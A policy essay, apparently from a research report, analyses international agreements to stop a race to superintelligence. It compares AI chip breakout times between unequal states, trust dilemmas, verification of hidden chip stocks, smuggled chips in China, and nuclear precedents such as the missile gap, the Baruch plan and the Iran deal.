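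The calculation assumes a response time of four months for every violator, which can't be right. Against B, state A can cut off chip supplies, impose damaging sanctions, or break out itself and finish first. B has few of these options against A. If an effective response to A took a year, A would need a breakout time of more than 15 months for its margin to be positive. A designer should therefore estimate the response time separately for each violator, based on who would respond and what they could do. Even with a positive margin, A would keep its head start. If its breakout time rose to 8 months, its margin would be one month, and it would still beat B by five months in an open sprint.

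The third view is that a gap is tolerable if the agreement leaves the weaker party better off than it would be with no agreement. A has its lead either way, but under the agreement it has at least promised not to use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates an international halt as a low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and a middling one for locking in a bad political order. It rates an American national project to win the race as a high risk for all of these except misuse. If states instead hold each other back by threatening sabotage, it rates the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control as middling. These ratings are the judgements of two people who favour a halt, and they apply to the world as a whole. An American-style project run by A would presumably be worse for B than they suggest.

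The claim that A's lead exists anyway is only partly true, though. In the earlier example, a factory with Huawei's output cut B's breakout time from 13 months to 7. If the agreement closed that factory, B would give up that six-month reduction in return for A's promise. B would have to compare the agreement with the position it could reach without one, which may be better than its present position.

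This third view also explains much better why B would sign than why A would comply.

### Trust between unequal states

Katzke and Futerman use a game to explain compliance, in which each of two states either holds back or races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. They argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because even the winner would run a serious risk of war, of losing control of the system, or of giving a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

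If Katzke and Futerman's payoffs are read in the order that fits their argument, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, then holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent, and this threshold falls as a race looks more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman don't work out the 11 per cent figure, but it illustrates their claim that verification can be far from perfect and still work.

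In their game the two states are identical. A and B are not, so here are some invented payoffs that reflect A's head start:

| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Both race | 5 | 1 |
| Only A races | 6 | 1 |
| Only B races | 4 | 2 |

A does fairly well in any race because it wins. Even if B races alone for a while, A can catch up. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that B will. B loses whenever A races, whether or not B races too, so B should hold back if there is any chance that A will.

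So, perhaps surprisingly, the weaker state needs less trust than the stronger one to refrain from racing. But B can also attack. Suppose that a limited strike on A's data centres is worth 3 to B, since it delays A but starts a small war. B then prefers to stay peaceful only if it thinks the chance that A will hold back is above 22 per cent. B's trust in A still matters, because whether B attacks depends on it.

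A will keep the agreement only if its leaders value mutual restraint (10) above racing alone (6). If they came to believe that they could win safely and rated racing alone at 11, they would race even if they were certain that B was holding back, so better inspection of B would not change their choice. The game would still be a trust dilemma for B, but A would do better by racing whatever B did.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that races despite knowing the danger. The United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence if it races, and a 20 per cent chance of seeing China build superintelligence if it holds back. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it accepts a 10 per cent risk to avoid a 20 per cent one. An agreement would reverse this decision if it brought the chance of a Chinese breakout below 10 per cent. If American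 leaders put their own risk of losing control at only 1 per cent, the agreement would have to bring that chance below 1 per cent. Neither threshold includes whatever they hoped to gain by winning.

The argument for restraint is therefore weakest for the state with the shortest breakout time, if it is confident of its own safety methods. But the risk of war doesn't depend on those methods. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a rival with no hope of winning has more reason to attack than one close behind, so A's large lead makes its race more likely to start a war. On the other hand, 11.8 months is a long time for safety work if A chooses to use it that way.

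We don't know which payoffs real governments have in mind. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds more like a payoff of 11 than 6. They also think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### An agreement that binds mostly one side

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a scenario, set in early 2026, in which the weaker state gets the stronger one to slow its AI development. An American company, working with the government, builds a system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and nobody steals the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to improve AI very quickly until they have superintelligence, and threatens war if development continues. To avoid a possible nuclear war,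 the two governments make a mostly one-directional agreement, under which China verifies that American development is moving slowly. China undergoes few inspections because it has so few chips. It might also get the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. Scher and Thiergart present the scenario as plausible but do not claim that it is the most likely.

It makes sense for inspectors to focus on one state, since most of the danger in such a world comes from it. An uneven distribution of chips also makes their work easier because, as Scher and Thiergart note elsewhere in the report, fewer governments then have to take part. C would probably favor this agreement too.

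What the United States would get is less clear. It would avoid a war, if it believed the threat. It would also gain time to learn how to control its systems without much fear that China would overtake it, but it could have most of that without signing anything. Scher and Thiergart say that a strong American lead, protected by export controls and very good model security, could let Washington control the most advanced AI through domestic regulation, at least for a while. But a purely domestic slowdown can't convince Beijing, which would have no way to check it. Signing would let the United States gain China's confidence by giving it access to American data centres.

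Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control fails when inspections reveal too much about a state's other forces. They hope that superintelligence projects are distinct enough to avoid this, for example if a state keeps large training clusters apart from the computers that run its military AI. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They put AI in general in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that checking one means seeing the other. Under a one-directional agreement, the United States would bear nearly all of this exposure.

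An American government would probably sign only if it took the threat of war seriously or feared what it was building. Fearon's argument makes the threat of war less believable, because a China with secure nuclear weapons has less to fear from an American superintelligence. But it also means the United States would give up less by signing, since a lead that can't defeat China's deterrent is worth less.

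The agreement would be more likely to outlast the crisis that produced it if it gave the United States more in return. The United States could ask China for access to chip factories and for limits on hidden chips, which matter little today but would matter more as China's stock of chips grew. It could also use the agreement to slow third countries.

### Disarmed states that can rearm

Nuclear strategists earlier asked similar questions about a world that had abolished the bomb. Abolition can't remove the knowledge, the people or the laboratories, so every former nuclear power could rearm. Thomas Schelling (2009) argued in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that to say whether a country "has the bomb", one needs a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and by when. He compared this to Switzerland, which doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The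 United States took about five years to build its first two weapons, while India, having already made some, might need a few weeks or less.

Schelling then argued that when a major war looked likely, each government would have to assume that the others were about to rearm, and would hurry to do so first. The first to succeed might attack its rivals' laboratories and stocks, or threaten to do so unless they let its inspectors in. It might also try to destroy an enemy's leadership and demand surrender. He expected a "nervous world" in which governments kept hair-trigger plans to rebuild and lists of targets to hit.

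He also saw ways it might stay calm. States could make clear that they would answer any rearmament at once. Or they could agree in a crisis to rearm together, each building a small arsenal under the inspections that had previously verified disarmament. A Brookings paper (2012), sceptical of abolition but not opposed to it, similarly calls for clear rules on when major powers may rearm after a violation.

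The threat to match a breakout works if the parties can break out at about the same speed. A state that is a few weeks behind in rebuilding nuclear weapons can still end up with enough of them to deter the leader. B is almost a year behind A, so its threat to match a breakout wouldn't deter A much. An agreement to break out together, under inspection, would also favour A unless it gave B a share of A's chips or of the resulting system. If an AI treaty included rules for its own collapse, those rules would have to settle questions like this.

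B would have a large advantage over Schelling's states, which had given up their strongest weapons, because an AI agreement would leave the nuclear powers with theirs. In *Arms and Influence*, quoted on the blog Isegoria, Schelling explained that a state whose forces can survive an attack without warning can wait when the evidence is ambiguous, and that its enemy can then be calmer too. A secure nuclear force might let B wait in the same way after a doubtful report about A's data centres. That depends on B continuing to believe that A's AI couldn't defeat its force, which is the point on which Fearon and the people he is answering disagree.

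Schelling's critics thought he had made the disarmed world too frightening. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that governments would weigh the costs before rearming, and that the world could disarm only after relations between the United States and Russia had improved. The Rising Powers Initiative summarises a scholarly criticism that Schelling treated lessons from the past as if they applied unchanged to the future. The point about relations is a good one for nuclear abolition, which would take decades of negotiation, but it is much weaker for AI. In Scher and Thiergart's story the parties sign under threat of war, so they would have very little goodwill toward each other.

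How well a withdrawal clause works depends on the fastest party's breakout time. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that under MIRI's draft treaty, a state that leaves must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its monitored chip clusters, and the others may still act against it afterwards if it races. The clause would work well for B, which needs 13 months to break out. A could break out in a tenth of the notice period, so the clause would bind A only if A was not racing.

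### States outside the agreement and states too weak to matter yet

A state that hasn't signed can have the same chips as B and still be more dangerous, because nobody inspects it. If the others took nine months to detect its project instead of three, its margin would be zero. The MIRI team also describes how an outsider could break up an agreement among the rest. If some parties have their own chips and aren't sure they can stop the outsider's project, they may abandon the agreement and race as well.

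C is no threat to anyone for the next 16 years, but another party could cheat by moving researchers or secret work there. The MIRI team's draft treaty offers states like C access to computing. The team also proposes helping them with the costs of monitoring and banning imports of AI services from states that stay out. C benefits from A's restraint whether or not it signs, so these incentives probably have to be its main reason to join.

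## Planning when a rival's breakout time is uncertain

The calculations so far assumed that A knows B's breakout time exactly. In practice, only B comes close to knowing it. B's government can ask its companies how many chips they hold and its engineers how long they would need to prepare a large run, while A has to work from customs data, satellite pictures and intelligence reports. Even B's estimate is uncertain, because its companies may not tell the government about all their chips, and neither state knows W, the amount of computation the forbidden capability would require.

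A will therefore be tempted to plan on the shortest breakout time it finds plausible for B. If A assumes 13 months and B needs only nine, A may act too late and be unable to correct the mistake. If A assumes nine and B needs 13, A seems to lose only some money. Robert McNamara applied this reasoning to nuclear forces in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as US defence secretary: "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". But B can see what A buys, and B's planners will also assume the worst plausible case.

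### A hidden stock that may not exist

Suppose A has located 100,000 chips in B and can't rule out another 50,000. If the extra chips don't exist, B still needs 13 months to break out. If they do, its computing takes 6.7 months instead of 10, which cuts the total to 9.7. A's analysts would report that range, and a cautious planner would use the lower figure. The other parties need three months to detect a violation and four to respond, so planning on 9.7 months leaves a margin of 2.7 months instead of 6. Adding the same 50,000 chips to A's five million would shorten A's breakout time by less than two hours, so doubts about hidden chips matter most for states that have few chips.

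A still knows that it is ahead of B. Two states of similar strength can't be so sure. Suppose a state D has the same chips and set-up time as B, and each suspects the other of hiding 50,000 chips. Each knows that it needs 13 months itself and plans as if its rival needed 9.7. Each therefore believes that it is 3.3 months behind, and both are wrong. If each buys 50,000 chips to catch up and the suspicion remains, the same thing happens again:

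| | Chips each state has | Its true breakout time | Breakout time its rival plans on | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 13 months | 9.7 months | 6 months |
| After one purchase | 150,000 | 9.7 months | 8 months | 2.7 months |
| After two | 200,000 | 8 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| After three | 250,000 | 7 months | 6.3 months | 0 |

Nobody has cheated, but the margin is gone. A cap on chips would forbid these purchases and would also tempt each state to hide 50,000 chips, as its rival suspects it of doing.

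Rendall and colleagues expect this sort of disagreement to be common with AI, because AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles and measures of their capabilities are poor. They also worry about the opposite error, in which both sides go to war because each thinks it will probably win.

A planner who takes the worst value for every assumption can end up with a breakout time that hardly anyone would call plausible. Suppose A's planner assumes that B has 50,000 hidden chips, that B needs one month of set-up instead of three, and that W is half the usual figure. B's breakout time then falls to 4.3 months and its margin to −2.7 months. If each assumption has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and they are independent, the chance that all three are right is one in a thousand.

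Better chip counts would not reduce the uncertainty about W. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that nuclear inspectors can decide how often to visit by calculating how fast a state could enrich enough uranium for a bomb. There is no comparable science for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and nobody understands well how training computation turns into performance, so it is hard to say how often to inspect.

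### The smuggled chips in China

Analysts have studied one real stock of uncounted chips in some detail, the Nvidia chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that these amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The range given earlier, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, is the 90 per cent interval around this estimate. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

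Epoch AI blended two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. The first starts from court indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion or disappearance of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them in two cases. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gives 700,000 with a wider range.

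The weakest step is the allowance for unnoticed smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but treats anything from 10 to 80 per cent as possible. It bases the figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the evidence can't settle which end of the range is right. Other estimates are fairly close but not independent. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 builds on CNAS (2025), which estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's market method follows the same CNAS model.

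How much the choice of figure matters depends on W. Suppose that the other parties could watch every chip in China except the smuggled ones, and that China could secretly use all of those for one project. With the running example's three months of set-up, three of detection and four of response, China's margin would be:

| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | W = 10^27 | W = 3 × 10^27 | W = 10^28 |
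|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | −0.6 months | 6.3 months | 30.5 months |
| 660,000 | −2.5 months | 0.5 months | 11.2 months |
| 1.6 million | −3.4 months | −2.1 months | 2.3 months |

The agreement fails on every estimate for the smallest W and passes on every estimate for the largest. For the middle value, the result depends on which estimate the planner believes. All these margins could be too pessimistic, because the government would have to gather the chips from many different buyers, or too optimistic, because China might hide some of the chips it makes itself.

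The Chinese government may not know the number either. Selling these chips is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI, so the government has had less reason to track them. An honest Chinese declaration could therefore be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips, and the other parties would struggle to tell the mistake from a lie.

### The missile gap

American fears of a "missile gap" between 1957 and 1961 show what worst-case planning did with an uncertain stock of weapons. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first satellites. That December, US intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to a talking paper in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). They had lowered the figure by February 1960, though not nearly enough. Parkinson and Potter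 (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history of the episode released by the CIA, compare the February estimates with the numbers that analysts later established:

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed estimate | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force estimate | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The agencies had good evidence of Soviet missile tests but almost none of deployed missiles. By April 1960 they had checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. This baffled CIA analysts, who estimated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, whom someone should have noticed. The Air Force argued that American spying had missed the missiles. Large areas of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed, and the estimators decided that the lack of evidence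 didn't rule out a deployed force.

In fact, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to wait for a better model. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, was bluffing when he announced in February 1959 that mass production of ICBMs had begun, but a CIA paper that June accepted his claim as fact.

The services' estimates also matched their own interests. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, produced the highest, and the Army and Navy favoured the low end. Parkinson and Potter remark that the services' dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported their short-term interests.

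Satellites returned the first usable pictures in August 1960. By September 1961, analysts had used them to identify three Soviet missile complexes, all still under construction. The *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), since published by the State Department, cut the estimate of working launchers to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force still thought there had been about 50. The agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas. *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to another satellite mission late that year.

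By then the United States was already expanding its missile force. In early 1961 Time's *Defense* column counted ten large Atlas missiles and two submarines on patrol with 16 Polaris missiles each, against an estimated 50 Soviet ICBMs. In his first State of the Union message, President Kennedy said he had ordered faster work on the entire missile programme. McNamara then brought Polaris forward by nine to ten months, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1961). Time reported that Kennedy's programme soon included ten more Polaris submarines, for a total of 29, and 150 more Minuteman missiles.

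In WGBH's interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that he needed three or four weeks in office to find out that the gap actually favored the United States. The United States had around 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union around 300. Kennedy gave his first order before McNamara had finished checking.

The missile gap probably doesn't explain the whole build-up, which continued after the estimate of Soviet missiles was lowered. Plans in early 1961 called for 500 Minutemen, and a later planning paper, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, kept the force at an approved level of 1,000. McNamara did try to limit spending, and his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended forces that would cost about $3.1 billion less than the armed services had requested.

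### Why opening everything to inspectors is not a simple answer

If B let inspectors into every building, A could replace its range with a single number. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom agree to this. Inspectors learn about a state's other forces, for example where they are weak. So inspection has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose B would refrain from cheating if inspectors had at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it. If B can safely accept inspections with up to a 75 per cent chance, any level from 60 to 75 per cent will work. If B is safe only up to 40 per cent, no level works and there is no deal.

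Iraq is their clearest case. It had no weapons of mass destruction left by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so they didn't take the lack of evidence as a sign that its weapons programmes had ended. They had reasoned the same way about the missile gap, and this time it contributed to the 2003 invasion. Their suspicion had some basis. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so a planner who assumed the worst in 1990 would have been closer to the truth. After the war, it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

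Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, no matter how fast that state could arm or how slowly the other could respond. The other side would detect a breakout immediately and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. That last claim is doubtful for an AI agreement, because the other side would have stopped its own project and perhaps closed a chip factory, leaving it weaker when the breakout began than if it had never signed.

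Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to expose less where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the country, and more where the government is secretive and the military runs the sites. By that reasoning, AI inspections of commercial data centres would be safer for the United States than for China. However, chips are small and have many civilian uses, and Coe and Vaynman argue that both traits force inspectors to look more closely.

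Technical checks might reveal less than site visits. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that could prove roughly where they are without anyone visiting, if nobody can tamper with them. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want a secure processor beside each chip that would block forbidden work, so that details of permitted work would never have to leave the building. Both ideas would reduce what B has to reveal about its declared chips. But A's doubts are about undeclared chips, and to settle them B would have to open sites it has never listed, some of which it may have good military reasons to keep closed.

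### What narrows the range

The easiest step is for each state to declare its chips, but a state may have reasons to misreport them. If an agreement halves every declared stock, B can claim 130,000 chips when it has 100,000 and keep 65,000 instead of 50,000. If the agreement sets one ceiling for everybody, B gains by claiming too few. A state that fears an attack on its data centres would also rather look weak, while one that wants to deter an attack or impress its neighbours would rather look strong, as Khrushchev did.

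Inspectors can easily catch a state that overstates its chip count, since it can't show them chips it doesn't have. An understatement is much harder to catch. Scher and Thiergart would therefore begin by having inspectors visit the declared sites and count the chips to set a baseline, then use cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors could start this straight away, with no new technology. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, because few companies make chips and a large training run might be spread over many ordinary-looking sites. They also expect whistleblowers and interviews to work well. The missile gap offers some support for this, since Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, told his handlers in spring 1961 that the gap was a hoax.

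Supplier records can show how far off a declaration is. If B declares 110,000 chips and the manufacturers' records show that 125,000 reached it, B's breakout time lies between 11 and 12.1 months, which narrows the range from more than three months to about one. Trade records are cruder but already exist. In September Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, the difference would buy very roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents, though Epoch AI may have already counted some of them.

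A search that finds nothing should still lower A's estimate of the chance that B is hiding chips. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B has the hidden 50,000 chips, and inspectors run a search with an 80 per cent chance of finding them if they exist. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If the search had a 50 per cent chance of finding them, it falls to about 5 per cent. The American estimators of 1960 were right that an incomplete search couldn't rule the missiles out, but they should have lowered their estimates more than they did after 95 suspected sites yielded no confirmed missile base.

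### Weighing the worst case

In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's head of intelligence, asked for the missile estimate to give both the largest force the Soviet Union could have and the force it probably had. A planner who sees both figures can ask how likely the larger one is and how much harm would come from wrongly acting on it. Let p be the probability that the larger figure is correct, F the harm from reacting if it is wrong, and G the gain from reacting if it is correct. Reacting is worthwhile when p is greater than F / (F + G).

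In the invented payoffs used earlier, F is 4 and G is 1 for A, so, as before, A should race only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B is cheating. If A thought that losing to B would be a catastrophe, and so set G at 36, it should race if it is more than 10 per cent sure. This is the best argument for worst-case planning, and it is strong when a false alarm does little harm. But in an AI race, a false alarm could start the race or the war that A was afraid of. F may then be nearly as large as G, and the threshold would rise towards 50 per cent.

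The formula also needs a believable p, and the missile estimators would have supplied a bad one. They estimated 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961, and even the low end was 35 times the true number. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is proportionally much wider and therefore more credible, but its low end is close to the total that prosecutors and journalists have alleged. If several of those allegations turned out to be false, the true number could be below the range.

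Some reactions do little harm even if the worst case is false. If the parties agreed in advance on sanctions against a violator and could respond in three months instead of four, B's margin would grow by a month whether or not B had hidden chips. With the 50,000 hidden chips, the margin would be 3.7 months instead of 2.7, and B would not face new chips on A's side. A lower cap can also allow for hidden chips, but it burdens B even if B has hidden none.

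## What nuclear threshold states show about unequal breakout times

Governments have lived with unequal breakout times for nuclear weapons since 1945, when the United States had the bomb and every other state was years away from one. In January 1946 a State Department committee asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. Two months later, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed spreading the dangerous nuclear plants among nations.

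### The plan to spread the dangerous plants

The consultants, Barnard and colleagues, first considered banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. They rejected this because reactors and bombs need mostly the same mines, plants and materials, so inspectors would have had to judge what a government intended. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want such dreary work, or that they would recognise a factory that ran on a principle they had never heard of.

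The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Nations and companies could do the safer work, such as running small research reactors. Any uranium mine or separation plant in national hands would be illegal, so inspectors would no longer have to guess at motives. Finding such a site would be a clear danger signal, early enough for other states to act. The plan would therefore shorten detection time.

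The Authority's plants had to stand on some nation's territory, though, and the Authority couldn't defend them against that nation's army. So the plants and stockpiles would be spread among nations to keep a "strategic balance". If one nation seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize similar plants on theirs.

This example applies the same idea to state A, which has 5 million chips, and state B, which has 100,000. As before, A needs one month to set up and B needs three, and the other parties need four months to respond to an open breakout.

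| | A's breakout time | B's breakout time | A's margin | B's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips as they are now | 1.2 months | 13 months | −2.8 months | 9 months |
| 2.5 million chips in each state | 1.4 months | 3.4 months | −2.6 months | −0.6 months |
| 100,000 chips in each state | 11 months | 13 months | 7 months | 9 months |

Spreading the chips cuts A's head start from almost 12 months to two, the difference in set-up time. But with millions of chips in each state, nobody has time to respond if either breaks out, and A loses the protection it used to have against B. The balance is reassuring only when the chip stocks are small. Barnard and colleagues saw the same problem, and wanted the Authority to keep its stocks of bomb material as small as good engineering allowed.

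### Why the plan failed

The plan also needed a way to get from an American monopoly to a balance, and Barnard and colleagues left the timetable to negotiators. They thought the order of the steps would affect whether nations accepted the plan but not whether it worked. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could shorten another industrial country's five-year bomb project by as much as a year.

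The two governments then disagreed about the order of the steps. Bernard Baruch presented the American version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as controls came into force, so until the last stage it would still have bombs while the Soviet Union had stopped trying to build them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and discussing controls afterwards. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage, even briefly.

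A better timetable might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", because the two sides mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946, they argue, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts a Soviet diplomat privately telling one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The failure is therefore fairly weak evidence against balancing breakout times, but stronger evidence that a state close to catching up won't agree to stop while the leader keeps what it has. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years after Baruch's speech.

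### Measuring how far a state is from the bomb

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Scott Sagan (2010) asked how quickly governments with different levels of expertise and technology could build a weapon. He complained that political scientists often ignored the technology and that technical writers often ignored the politics. He also criticised careless claims, such as Greenpeace's statement that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months.

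A simpler approach is to count the states that have been able to make the explosive material. They can do this by enriching uranium, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, or by reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) found in *Almost nuclear* that 31 countries could do one or both at some point between 1939 and 2012. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some but gave them up. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* covers 253 plants and records when each was built and operated, whether it had foreign help, whether it had a military purpose, and whether it may have been secret.

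A laboratory that handles tiny amounts of plutonium and a large commercial plant both qualify a state as latent, so the count of 31 doesn't answer Sagan's question. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, use a narrower category, the threshold state, which could have at least one nuclear device within about three to six months of deciding to build it. Such a state also needs people who can design a warhead, a means of delivering it, military plans, and a policy of holding the option in reserve. They use "latency" only for states that acquired their abilities without meaning to create a weapons option.

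Most official estimates of breakout time cover only the first step, making enough material for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Levite and Dalton accept that this step is the easiest to measure but warn that the estimates can be very misleading. A state might have enough uranium and still need months to build a weapon that a missile can carry.

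The four countries most often discussed differ a great deal:

- Japan has been able to reprocess plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months, Levite and Dalton judge. At the end of 2023 it had more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory, enough for about a thousand bombs by the IAEA's measure, although plutonium from power reactors is awkward to use in weapons.
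- Germany has a commercial enrichment plant at Gronau, run by a company with British, Dutch and German owners. A German government would have to take over the plant in full view of its allies.
- Brazil's navy enriches uranium for a planned submarine. The country once dug two shafts for test explosions, but it sealed them in 1990 without using them.
- Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by June 2025, which is close to the 90 per cent used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, pointed out that no other state without nuclear weapons was enriching to that level.

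### The Iran deal's one-year target

The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) is the one major agreement that negotiators built around a target breakout time. American officials estimated that Iran could make the material for a bomb in two to three months, and they wanted at least a year. The breakout calculation resembles the one for chips. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and the time needed is the remaining work divided by the combined rate at which the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, can do it. A state starting with natural uranium needs roughly 5,000 units for one bomb, and each of Iran's oldest centrifuges does about 0.9 units a year.

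Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running, thousands more standing idle, and around ten tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The deal let it enrich with 5,060 of the oldest machines, keep 300 kilograms of uranium and enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent. Here are idealised results for the two situations, with a third row in which Iran keeps the deal's centrifuges but has a stock at 60 per cent:

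| | Work left for one bomb | Centrifuges | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 1,300 units | 10,000 | under 2 months |
| Under the deal | 3,900 units | 5,060 | 10 months |
| The deal's centrifuges, with a stock at 60 per cent | about 60 units | 5,060 | 5 days |

Real plants also lose time while engineers rearrange the centrifuges, which helps explain why the official estimates were somewhat longer. The cut in centrifuges alone would have doubled the breakout time, and the cut in low-enriched uranium alone would have tripled it. Low-enriched uranium matters so much because most enrichment work comes at the beginning, and about 99 per cent of it is done by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent.

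An AI agreement could have the same weakness, since breakout times shrink as the permitted models improve. Counting chips would not reveal this, just as counting centrifuges would not reveal a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

The limits were also temporary. The cap on centrifuges was due to loosen after about 10 years and the caps on uranium after 15. President Obama conceded in April 2015 that Iran's breakout time could shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15. Critics treated this as the deal's fatal flaw, while supporters answered that Iran was already two or three months from having enough material for a bomb.

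The deal didn't last long enough to settle the argument. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then exceeded them one by one, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, put it at one or two weeks.

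The United States could reverse its concessions faster than Iran could. It had mainly lifted sanctions, which it could restore with a signature, while Iran had removed centrifuges and shipped out uranium, and needed years to recover its position. This made the deal safer for the United States while it lasted, but also made it easy for Washington to leave. In the running example, B would take the same risk as Iran if it scrapped chips in return for A's promise to share technology.

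### The attacks on Iran and the missing uranium

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Britain, France and Germany then brought back UN sanctions, and Iran declared that the 2015 nuclear deal no longer bound it. Israel and the United States attacked again in a broader war that began on 28 February 2026.

The bombing destroyed or damaged Iran's main enrichment plants, which probably lengthened its breakout time but left other states much less sure what that time was. Inspectors haven't accounted for the 440 kilograms of enriched uranium since June 2025. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. They still haven't been inside, and the IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*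 (Weiss, 2026), which relays a Reuters report on a confidential IAEA document.

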